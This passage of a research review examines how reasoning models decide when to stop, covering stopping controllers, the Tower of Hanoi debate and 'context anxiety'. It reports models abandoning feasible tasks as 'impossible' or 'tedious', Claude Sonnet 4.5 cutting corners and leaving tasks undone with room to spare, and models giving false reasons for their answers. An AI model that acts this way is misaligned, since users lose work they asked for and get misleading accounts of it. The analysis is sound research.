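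These gains are large, but they may come partly from the second model, which supplies a judgment that the first didn't have. They may also be noisy. The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 responses, yet every SmartSwitch score on the two 30-problem competitions corresponds to a whole number of problems solved, as you would expect from a single run.

In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on logic grids, arithmetic puzzles and planning problems, where they could check whether an abandoned line of reasoning was promising. A language model labeled each step of the trace, and a program tracked what Qwen3-8B had established and which possibilities remained open. Because these puzzles have a finite number of possibilities, the program could work out whether a solution was still reachable from the line Qwen3-8B had abandoned.

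Abandoning a workable line of reasoning mostly wasted tokens. The model typically wrote 20.8% of its trace on other approaches after leaving a hypothesis that could still succeed, and 46.7% after leaving an achievable subgoal. Traces with these lapses were only slightly more likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of the same length, with odds ratios of 1.07 for hypotheses and 1.24 for subgoals. But comparing traces of equal length leaves out any harm from the added length, so the real effect on accuracy may be larger.

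Abandoning a complete, correct solution did more damage. In a sixth to a third of failed traces, the model had already reached such a solution. After it began searching again, most of these traces ended with a wrong answer or hit the length limit. This fits Zhou and Rong's MATH-500 data, where 3.4% of traces had a right answer early but ended wrong. About 23% of traces failed, so this is roughly one failure in seven.

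It doesn't follow that a model should never recheck a finished solution, since most of the traces in which Qwen3-8B did so ended correctly.

The results also cast doubt on switching words as a sign of underthinking. Half of the steps flagged by these words abandoned lines of reasoning that could no longer succeed, so a penalty on "alternatively" would also discourage sensible changes of direction. Li and colleagues' labels for this kind of underthinking are less well supported than their other labels. Expert reviewers confirmed only 32% of them, compared with 77% of the labels for attempts made after a correct solution, though reviewers could rarely judge from the text alone whether a line was still workable.

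*SmartSwitch* and *ARBOR* may both be right about the problems they study. A model that abandons a good approach to a small puzzle can often find another or return to the first, but a competition problem may have only one approach that the model can complete.

### Adding a controller to a fixed model

A controller is a small program that monitors a model's reasoning and decides when to end it. If the controller saves tokens without changing the model or losing accuracy, the model's stopping policy was wasting those tokens.

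Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, trained a controller with the reward

r = A − λ · L

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens so far, and λ is the price per token. They cut each training trace after every paragraph, made the model answer, and graded the result. This gave them the reward for stopping at every point. The controller reads the model's internal state at the end of each paragraph and outputs a probability of stopping.

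Many earlier controllers stop the model's reasoning once the current answer seems likely enough to be right. That rule doesn't account for how much further reasoning could improve the answer. Suppose two traces each have a 40% chance of a right answer now, and 200 more tokens would raise the first to 90% and leave the second unchanged. A confidence threshold treats them alike, but the controller should continue only the first.

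The table shows results for the setting with the best combined score for length and accuracy. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and AIME is a hard math competition. DRPO-7B is a version of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to be brief.

| Model | Test | Tokens, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Points lost per 1,000 tokens saved |
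|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1,219 → 496 | 88.7% → 88.0% | 1.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 3,377 → 1,325 | 77.4% → 78.1% | none |
| | AIME | 9,873 → 9,190 | 48.0% → 47.1% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 278 → 223 | 93.4% → 92.7% | 12.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 1,126 → 728 | 92.3% → 89.4% | 7.3 |
| | AIME | 6,001 → 5,617 | 67.5% → 66.0% | 3.9 |
| DRPO-7B | GSM8K | 398 → 322 | 91.5% → 91.0% | 6.6 |
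| | MATH-500 | 1,096 → 807 | 85.6% → 85.7% | none |
| | AIME | 4,359 → 2,006 | 44.4% → 36.9% | 3.2 |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much 1,000 tokens must be worth, as a share of a right answer, for stopping earlier to be worthwhile. On GSM8K, the threshold is 1% for the distilled model and almost 13% for GPT-OSS-20B. The distilled model therefore stops much too late for many users, while GPT-OSS-20B has few tokens to save on easy problems. On AIME, the controller cut the distilled model's traces by only 7%, presumably because more reasoning on hard problems is often worth the extra tokens.

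*ESTAR* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces a classifier that estimates whether stopping now would give the same answer as the full trace, based on the model's token probabilities and the stability of its predicted answer. On medical licensing questions, it shortened Qwen3-8B's traces from 2,412 tokens to 549, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.8%. On AIME, it halved the length, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem in 30.

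In the paper's best-known result, Wang and colleagues cut the output from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, while accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%. The result comes from a version that also retrained the model to propose stopping points. The retraining changed what the model wrote, so this larger saving is weaker evidence about where the original model stopped.

Other controllers have done worse. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten other methods, counting the tokens used to decide when to stop. On math and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning. One method matched this score but saved few tokens, and every other method lost accuracy. Two of the better compromises between accuracy and token use scored 77.3%. One learned controller cut another model's accuracy from 74.9% to 28.6%. Zhou and Rong's team replayed 44 stopping rules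 on their smallest model, and none improved accuracy while saving tokens.

These results suggest that some models overthink on easier problems, and that no simple rule fixes this reliably. The successful controllers rely on signals from inside the model, so the network already contains information that its stopping policy doesn't fully use. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning models have implicit information about when to stop, but that the usual way of sampling tokens hides it. The distilled model learned from the traces of R1, whose reward had no length penalty, and it stops late even on ordinary math problems. Its late stops therefore seem to come more from the missing penalty than from poor generalization.

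### Past the model's own ending

These controllers never run past the point where the model would have stopped, so none of them can detect underthinking in the sense of ending a trace too soon. Detecting it requires forcing the model to continue. Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues (2025), cited by Nohara and colleagues, found that extending a fixed model's reasoning can lower accuracy, though the model's unfamiliarity with being forced to continue may explain some of the loss.

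Any text that researchers insert to prolong a trace can also affect the result. At 90 points where their small model had the right answer, Zhou and Rong's team added a sentence saying that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was then right only 32% of the time when they made it answer immediately, but 94% of the time when they let it continue, almost the same as without the false correction.

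Forced stops are also unfamiliar to models, and some keep reasoning after one. Ehab and El Gadarri's team found that when they closed the trace very early, the distilled model often carried on reasoning in its answer. To prevent this, they started the answer with the opening of a box for the final result. But on some MATH-500 problems the model normally finishes its working in the answer, so the box also lowered its accuracy with full traces. The 77.4% in the table is therefore lower than what the model can do, and the apparent gain to 78.1% may disappear when the model can answer freely.

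A model that is forced to stop early can also give a right answer with too little support. Nguyen and colleagues had another model judge whether the reasoning before the cut justified the answer, and for some correct answers the justification was weaker than in the full trace. An accuracy score doesn't measure this difference, but it would matter to a student who needs to follow the solution.

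## Why do models shorten long answers whose method they know?

Some answers are long but need little thought at any step. A model may be able to produce every line and still stop early or produce the rest carelessly. Researchers have argued about this most in the case of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose method fits in a few lines of code but whose solution can take thousands of moves.

The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take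 255 and ten take 1,023.

### Accuracy collapsed and traces got shorter

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) tested reasoning models on this and three other puzzles. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens and answered each puzzle size 25 times. A program checked every move, and one wrong move made the whole list a failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

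The reasoning traces got longer as the puzzles got larger, until about the point where accuracy collapsed. After that they got shorter, although most were far below the length limit. The drop was sharpest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how much these models can gain from more thinking.

The models shortened their traces, which is different from abbreviating their answers. Accuracy collapsed in the lists of moves, and most of the failed lists seem to have contained wrong moves, not just missing ones. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50, and with ten disks around move 100. The researchers kept only answers in the requested format, so a reply that gave a program instead of the list shouldn't have counted.

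Putting the method in the prompt hardly helped, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying it out. When critics objected that the models already knew this famous method, Shojaee and colleagues pointed to the same result on a less familiar puzzle, Checkers Jumping. But their method for that puzzle was to try every legal move and backtrack, so a model following it still had to search for the solution.

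### What the models wrote when they stopped

Lawsen's reply, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, is an odd source. The Decoder reported that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire". Some of its points still hold up, including the point that River Crossing, one of the other puzzles, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped puzzles of those sizes.

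On the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that the models understood the solution and chose not to write it all out. Lawsen cited a model's remark about stopping to avoid excessive length, which came from someone else's replication on Twitter, not from Apple's data. Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the 15-disk solution. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledged in a footnote that there were too few trials for strong statistics. The programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they could have written out every move, because recalling a short procedure is much easier than tracking disks through thousands of moves.

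In the corrected version of the comment, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the lists reach the output limit, and therefore suggests that models "may be poorly calibrated" about how much they can write.

Two other critics gave models the puzzle and read the replies. Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try, and called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone". Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave R1 ten disks. Early in its trace, R1 worked out that the solution takes 1,023 moves, called it "impossible" to generate them all manually, and looked for a shortcut without finding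 one.

These replies suggest that the traces get shorter because the model rejects the task instead of working through the moves. A trace that works through the moves gets longer with every added disk, but a rejection can be short for any number of disks.

### How long is the list, and how likely is it to be right?

Lawsen estimates that the list takes about 10 tokens per move. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that a list of T tokens has no errors is p^T.

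| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of 64,000 | Flawless at 99.99% per token | Flawless at 99.9% per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 2% | about 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | about 0 | about 0 |

The output limit doesn't explain a failure at eight disks, where writing the list twice, once in the trace and once in the answer, would take only about 5,100 tokens. At 12 disks, writing it twice would take about 81,900 tokens, which exceeds the limit, and at 15 disks the list can't fit even once. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 from their revised paper.

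The risk of error explains much more. If half the eight-disk lists contain an error by about move 45, the model gets about 1.5% of its moves wrong, and its chance of getting all 255 right is about 2%. A success rate that low doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. At 1.5% per move, a model would solve only 62% of five-disk puzzles, and Claude solved nearly all of them. So errors per move must have become more frequent as the puzzles grew. Larger puzzles may be harder to keep track of, or the model may have worked on them less carefully, as in the unreasoned lists that Chan saw. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Careless work explains that more easily than a steady error rate does.

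Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. When R1 always picked its most probable token, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with sampling. Unlucky sampling is therefore not the main cause, but errors can still accumulate because the most probable token can be wrong.

Whether a model should start writing the list depends heavily on its error rate. Suppose only a fully correct list has any value. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the eight-disk list is worth writing if 1,000 tokens are worth less than about 30% of a correct list. At 99.9%, that threshold drops to about 3%. For ten disks, the same drop in accuracy lowers the threshold from about 3.5% to practically zero. A model would therefore need a good estimate of its own accuracy to judge which puzzle sizes are too large to attempt, and *TRIAGE* found that models are poor at much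 simpler forecasts about their own work.

A model can also use tokens to reduce its errors. Suppose a model that gets 1% of moves wrong works out each move three times independently and takes the majority answer. Its error rate falls to about 0.03%, and its chance of producing a flawless eight-disk list rises from 8% to 93%. This takes about 7,650 tokens, only 12% of the limit. So expecting to fail justifies giving up only if checking wouldn't help or would take more tokens than the answer is worth.

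### A few moves at a time

Asking for only a few moves at a time should help if the length of the reply is the problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of three to ten disks, giving the current position in each request and asking for a fixed number of further moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. With only ten trials per size, even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, but the change clearly didn't produce a large improvement.

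This counts against the idea that the models would have succeeded if they had not shortened their answers. It fits well with the explanation that errors accumulate, because a run needs 255 correct moves no matter how many requests they are split across.

Total token use fell on the largest puzzles, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues warn against using it to measure effort. A run that fails on its first request uses few tokens however hard the model tried. They prefer the average per request, which also rose with difficulty and then fell once puzzles were too large for the model to solve. They conclude that the model implicitly recognizes when it can't solve a puzzle. But early failures may also distort this average, though less than the total, because it then covers mainly opening moves, which may take less thought than later ones.

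They also had two copies of the model take turns solving the puzzle, with a shared memory of the moves. The pair did worse and was already struggling at four disks, yet its token use stayed high. In most trials, the two copies made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. This counts against the idea that Gemini saves effort when it recognizes a hopeless puzzle, since it faced the same puzzles in both experiments.

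In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues found something similar when they connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated puzzle that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, and they had a command for ending the game. They collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole list of moves in one reply, typically because they kept returning to earlier positions. With eight disks, a model that returned to a position repeated what it had done there about 40% of the time. The study ran each condition only once, so the exact sizes may not be reliable. In the single-reply condition, no answer reached even a reduced limit of 30,000 tokens, which is further evidence that the token limit didn't cause the failures.

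Gemini could also write a long list when the moves were easy. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it solvable versions of River Crossing, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. Gemini solved this version reliably and with few tokens. It used the most tokens on the versions with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which have few valid solutions. It failed most often on the five-pair version, where its effort was near its highest.

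### Good judgment, false belief or habit?

Chan calls the shorter traces "evidence of good judgment" and says that a person asked for 1,023 moves would also write a script. Under this explanation, called rational abandonment, the model stops because success is too unlikely or the list isn't worth the tokens. The error calculation and Claude Opus 4's output, which describes the task as error-prone, both support this explanation. A program is also more useful than the list to almost anyone outside an experiment.

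Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior fits this explanation less well. A model that had good reason not to write the list would have stopped after giving the algorithm. Claude went on to print a list in the format the prompt asked for, without working it out. A complete list for nine disks takes about 5,100 tokens and is useless if it is wrong.

Training could have taught models to give up like this. If training penalizes length, the shortest attempt scores best on problems that a model always fails, so the model would learn to fail quickly on similar problems. It would then stop too early for a user who gives a small chance of success more weight than the training reward gave it. Outsiders don't know whether o3-mini, whose traces shrank the most, was trained with such a penalty.

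A false belief about output limits would explain the reasons the models gave for stopping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that nine disks needed too many tokens, but the list takes about 8% of its output limit. R1 called the ten-disk list impossible, but that list takes 16% of R1's limit. Shojaee and colleagues' prompt didn't mention the limit, so it would not have corrected such a belief. However, the models' statements may not describe what caused them to stop, and the belief would not explain Gemini's failures on short requests.

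Models may also learn to abbreviate from their training text. People who explain the Tower of Hanoi usually show two or three disks, state the rule and omit the remaining moves. A model that imitates them will write that the pattern continues, whether or not it has room for more. R1's comments about tedium sound like this kind of imitation. Goedecke found that R1 made them on smaller puzzles too but still worked through the moves, so the comments alone didn't make it stop. Gemini's River Crossing lists also show that models don't always abbreviate a list of 200 moves.

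A researcher could help separate the three explanations by asking for an equally long answer that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as the even numbers up to 2,000. If a model finishes that list but cuts short a list of Tower of Hanoi moves of the same length, the likely reason is the risk of error. If it cuts both short, the risk of error can't be the whole reason. The researcher could then tell the model its output limit, which should correct a false belief about the limit but have little effect on a habit of shortening.

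### Newer models

The models in this dispute are now several generations old. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested some later models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low effort, with the best strategy for each puzzle in the prompt. In one condition, a program prompted the model for one move per call and showed it only the current position.

On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's chance of error was at most 8% on every move. Because the errors were spread evenly, repeating each call and taking a vote works well. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time at a few positions, so voting tended to select the wrong move. GPT-5.2 met such positions with 15 pieces on each side, a puzzle that takes 255 moves, the same number as eight-disk Hanoi. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer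 is worth continuing. A well-calibrated model would spend extra effort on the difficult positions. When Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini plan eight moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed, it could solve Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces a side, compared with 11 when it voted on single moves.

Another condition let the model choose where to stop. It wrote as many moves as it could, and a new call continued from the position it had reached, so stopping early lost no progress. GPT-5.2 did better this way on the larger puzzles than with one move per call. Pushkin and Abbé think this is because it sometimes started from an easy position and, once on the right path, tended to stay on it. The same setup could measure calibration directly by comparing where a model stops with where its errors usually begin.

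The best evidence on shorter reasoning in 2026 models comes from a task whose answer is a single digit, 0 or 1, so there is no long answer to shorten. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight models logical rules and facts and asked whether these proved a certain statement. The hardest proofs were 22 steps deep, and the researchers made half the statements unprovable by altering one fact. Most models had a limit of 64,000 output tokens, and they ran at high effort where that was an option.

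All the models did well on shallow proofs, but most were near chance beyond a depth of ten. GPT-5.5, the best of them, fell to 67% at a depth of 20. The traces stopped growing as the proofs got deeper, except in the Qwen3.5 models, which often ran out of tokens. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not that was correct. The paper describes this as models "effectively giving up".

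These models' answers contained false reasons, whereas the 2025 models' outputs stated that they were stopping. At a depth of 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements on the grounds that support was missing, though it was there. It also rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but only 11% of those traces identified the fact that was missing. A user can see that a list breaks off, but would have to check the proof to notice the false reason.

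Giving up may be reasonable on the deepest problems. Their rules and facts alone take about 62,000 tokens, and a proof needs all of them, so a trace that covered each one once could use up the whole limit. Guessing is right half the time, so a perfect proof could add at most 50 percentage points. But at a depth of ten, where the text is only about 2,500 tokens, four of the open models already averaged just 70% accuracy.

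Some of these failures may not involve reduced effort. Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran another test in which every question came with about 2,600 tokens of rules and facts, however deep the proof. The same four models averaged 68% at a depth of ten. But they scored only 86% even when the statement repeated one of the listed facts, correctly or with an error, compared with 99% when the text was 133 tokens long. A model that overlooks a fact in a long text will answer "unprovable" even if it searches with full effort.

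## Do stopping habits persist where the reason for them is gone?

A researcher can test whether a stop is a misgeneralized habit by keeping the cue but removing the reason for stopping that went with it in training.

For the model that breaks off long lists, a full test has four conditions, so that the list's length and the cutoff vary separately. Suppose the model breaks off its lists at these rates:

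| | Cutoff in force | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Long list | 80% | 75% |
| Short list | 10% | 5% |

The model breaks off long lists only 5 points less often when the cutoff is removed, but 70 points less often when the lists are shortened. It responds to length, because a model that responded to the cutoff would break off few long lists once the cutoff was gone.

The prompt has to state that no cutoff applies, and the researcher should check that the model has registered this, for instance by asking it how much room it has left.

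### Rats and a food they no longer eat

Animal psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then pair the pellets with a drug that causes nausea until the rats stop eating them. When the rats return to the lever, pressing it produces no pellets, so they can't learn during the test that it now leads to something unpleasant. A rat that presses less is using what it knows about the pellets, while one that presses as much as before has a habit in the technical sense, because the lever triggers the response whether or not the rat wants the pellets.

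Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1981 that rats pressed a lever less once the food they had worked for lost its value. Adams found in 1982 that this depended on the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as those whose pellets had kept their value.

The equivalent test for a language model would be to make saved tokens worthless and see whether the model still saves them. Lifting a cutoff is slightly different because it changes what continuing leads to, not the value of the result. Animal researchers test that kind of change separately, by breaking the link between pressing the lever and getting food. Unlike a rat, a language model can also read about the change in its prompt. The rat experiments therefore offer a good design, but they don't show how much training would make a model stop without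 regard to what it loses by stopping.

### A context window with room to spare

The best-known case of an apparently outdated stopping habit involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. According to Anthropic, the model is built to track the tokens available in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. Cognition tested the model while rebuilding its coding agent, Devin, around it.

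*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Cognition's finding that Sonnet 4.5 began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions to finish as its context window filled. The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks undone with ample room remaining. Cognition wrote that the model underestimated how many tokens it had left and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". Developers call this behavior "context anxiety", though the evidence can be explained without assuming an emotion.

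To remedy this, Cognition turned on a version with a one-million-token context window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally.

Wrapping up early can be a sensible response to a wrong estimate. Suppose an agent has used half of a 200,000-token window and needs 60,000 more tokens to finish. A finished job is worth 1, a tidy partial result 0.4, and a job that runs out of room 0. If the agent estimates that it has 30,000 tokens left, wrapping up is the better choice given that estimate, although it really has 100,000 and should continue. With a million-token window, it would have 900,000 left. Even if it again estimated only 30% of the true figure, it would expect to have 270,000 tokens, enough to make continuing the better choice.

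The remedy replaced an underestimate with an overestimate, since the agent could use only 200,000 tokens. That is safe only if another program steps in before the agent reaches the cap, and Cognition said it now had to plan for when to intervene.

This remedy would also eliminate a habit of stopping whenever the window looks nearly full, because the window no longer looks that way. A better test would give the agent a job that needs only 5,000 more tokens. An agent acting on its estimate that 30,000 tokens remain would finish the job, while one with the habit would still stop early. Cognition's account describes a developer's experience with a product, without a controlled trial or published rates, so it can't show which explanation is right.

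### Shortening the history or starting afresh

An Anthropic engineering post on building apps with long-running agents describes a rough version of the cue-removal test. It compares two ways of handling a full context window. In compaction, the harness (the program that runs the agent) replaces the earlier history with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a context reset, a new agent starts with an empty window and a handoff note.

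Compaction and resets both let the work continue past the context limit, which removes most of the reason to wrap up. But with compaction alone, Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up early often enough that Anthropic had to use resets, which solved the problem by giving the model a fresh window. A habit tied to the state of the window would produce this pattern.

A false belief could also cause early stopping, if the agent kept underestimating its remaining context after compaction. Compaction also loses information, so a sensible agent might still prefer to finish before it happens. The post gives no rates for either method.

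No one outside Anthropic knows why Sonnet 4.5 learned this. One plausible explanation is that many training runs ended when the context window filled, so agents that submitted something before then earned more reward. If so, a filling window was once a useful cue to stop, compaction would have made it misleading, and the stops would be a result of misgeneralization.

According to the same post, the later Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior, and Anthropic dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone in Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

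### Remarks about length in six models

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic study of context anxiety. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles of two to twelve disks and searched the reasoning traces for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out. They counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up with such a remark, and as capability-driven if it tried and got the answer wrong.

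| Model | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 is near the bottom of this table, although the term became famous because of its behavior. In Devin, it cut work short late in long sessions, whereas these puzzles start with a nearly empty context window. Answer length and the fullness of the window may be different cues for stopping.

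The classification is also rough. Language models labeled the traces, and compared with human judgments on 50 of them, the models missed 20% of such remarks and wrongly flagged 21% of the traces without them.

Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behavior to bad estimates of length. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens its answer had taken. The estimates were about 24% too high when the trace contained a remark about length and 19% too low when it didn't.

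But an error of 24% is too small to explain most of the refusals. By the paper's figures, a move takes about 13 tokens, or about 25 in Claude's tokenizer. The 1,023 moves for ten disks take about 13,300 tokens of R1's 60,000-token limit, and even an estimate 24% too high, about 16,500, fits easily. For Claude, the list takes about 25,600 tokens and the inflated estimate is 31,700, about half of its 64,000-token limit. A model that refuses on grounds of length must therefore also be wrong about its limit, or never compare its estimate with the limit. The researchers also asked for the estimates only afterwards, so a model that wrote part of the list but gave the length of the full list will seem to overestimate.

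At twelve disks, some refusals may have been correct. At 25 tokens per move, listing all 4,095 moves would take over 102,000 tokens, far more than Claude's limit. Some answers may have used fewer tokens per move, since the paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles.

Igbinedion and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when a trace contained a remark about length. Correct answers with such remarks were also 54% longer than those without. Both findings are correlations, and an attempt that is already going badly may prompt the remark. A longer trace also has more places for one to occur.

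### Halving the remarks without solving the puzzle

They then tried to remove the behavior by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning traces that reached a correct solution and contained no remarks about length. The training puzzles all had an even number of disks, and the test puzzles had an odd number. They trained a comparison model on correct traces with the remarks left in.

| Disks | Length remarks, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy, comparison model |
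|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 3.3% → 6.7% | 0.0% |

With only 30 puzzles of each size, the gain at seven disks is one more puzzle solved. The list of moves there takes only about 1,650 tokens, so the model's remarks about its length were mistaken. Retraining nearly halved these remarks, but the model still failed 28 of the 30 puzzles. It evidently couldn't have solved most of the puzzles it had given up on. The retrained model also wrote up to 38,000 tokens on failed attempts, so a user could pay much more and still get a wrong answer.

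The best evidence that the training helped beyond the puzzle is the shortest-path task on a five-by-five grid, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0%. But the comparison model reached 23.3%, so most of the gain came from training on correct traces, not from removing the remarks.

Other agents err in the opposite direction. *BAGEN* (2026) lists "persistent optimism" among the ways agents misjudge whether a task will fit its budget, and *TRIAGE* likewise found that models set aside far too few tokens. *BAGEN* also tried ending each run as soon as the model predicted it couldn't finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. A model's forecast that a task won't fit can therefore be a useful reason to stop, even if it is sometimes wrong.

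### Newer models with a gauge in view

The clearest test on late-2026 models is *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models a command for compacting their own history, a live indicator of how much of the context window they had used, and a warning when it was nearly full. The main task was to answer 90 questions about US government finances from a large set of documents. The models had an instruction to consider compacting only once they had used 85% of the window.

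Most models waited until about that point. When the researchers removed the instruction, three of the four compacted much earlier. With a 128,000-token window, Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from about 84% full to 29%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's moved from 83% to 40% with a 256,000-token window. Claude Opus 5.5, which had almost never compacted with the instruction, did so regularly without it, at a median of 16% full in a 128,000-token window. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

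Devoto and colleagues also use the term "context anxiety" for early compaction, but the agent continues working afterwards, so it isn't an early stop. Compacting early does discard detail to save room that the agent doesn't yet need. If the indicator remained in view without the instruction, a false belief about the remaining room is unlikely to explain the early compaction. With windows of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness compacted for them once the window was 80% full. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

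One sentence in the prompt was enough to delay the compaction, so instructions can override this default, unlike the overtrained rat's lever pressing. Devoto and colleagues conjecture that the default comes from training that favors short contexts, and they note that Kimi K3's developers penalized overly long attempts during reinforcement learning. If that is the cause, the penalty may be too high for users with plenty of context space. But early compaction can also be efficient. With a tight window of 32,000 tokens, Kimi processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own history, and scored slightly higher.

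With a 64,000-token window, Opus 5.5 also mostly responded to the warning by acknowledging it and giving its final answer, while the other models mostly compacted and continued. Opus compacted in only 4% of tasks overall, and with small windows it scored below the version in which the harness compacted automatically. Because it could have compacted to make room, running out of space was no longer a good reason to stop. Some of its answers may have been ready anyway, and Devoto and colleagues don't report how many were right. Still, the behavior resembles Sonnet 4.5's early wrap-up closely enough that the improvement Anthropic reported in Opus 4.5 may not hold for every model and harness.

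### When the penalty is known

In all of these studies, the penalty for length in training was unknown. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) set the penalty themselves. They studied the choice between shorter and longer ways of phrasing a sentence. Choosing the shorter phrasing saves much less than ending a task early, but studying this choice let them see how far a learned habit of brevity spreads.

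They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. A correct sentence in the right format earned 1, minus λ for each token. Many of the sentences had two equally correct forms, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". Some runs also had KL regularization, a term that penalizes the model for drifting away from its original word probabilities. With that term, the best policy satisfies

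log [π*(s) / π*(l)] = log [π_ref(s) / π_ref(l)] + λ · Δ / β

Here s and l are the short and long forms, π_ref is the original model, π* is the best policy under the reward, Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β is the strength of the KL term. In the experiment, β was 0.04. When the short form saves one token, a model that originally used it half the time should use it 56% of the time at λ = 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. Without the KL term, nothing balances the penalty, and the preference for the short form keeps growing throughout training.

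Without the KL term, every penalty above zero led the models to leave out "that" over 98% of the time in both trained constructions where it was optional. With the KL term, the preference for omitting it grew more gradually as the penalty rose.

Clark and colleagues then tested choices that the training sentences had never included.

| Untrained choice (short / long) | Tokens saved | Did the penalty increase the short form? |
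|---|---|---|
| sure the door was locked / sure that the door was locked | 1 | Yes |
| so we could follow / so that we could follow | 1 | Yes |
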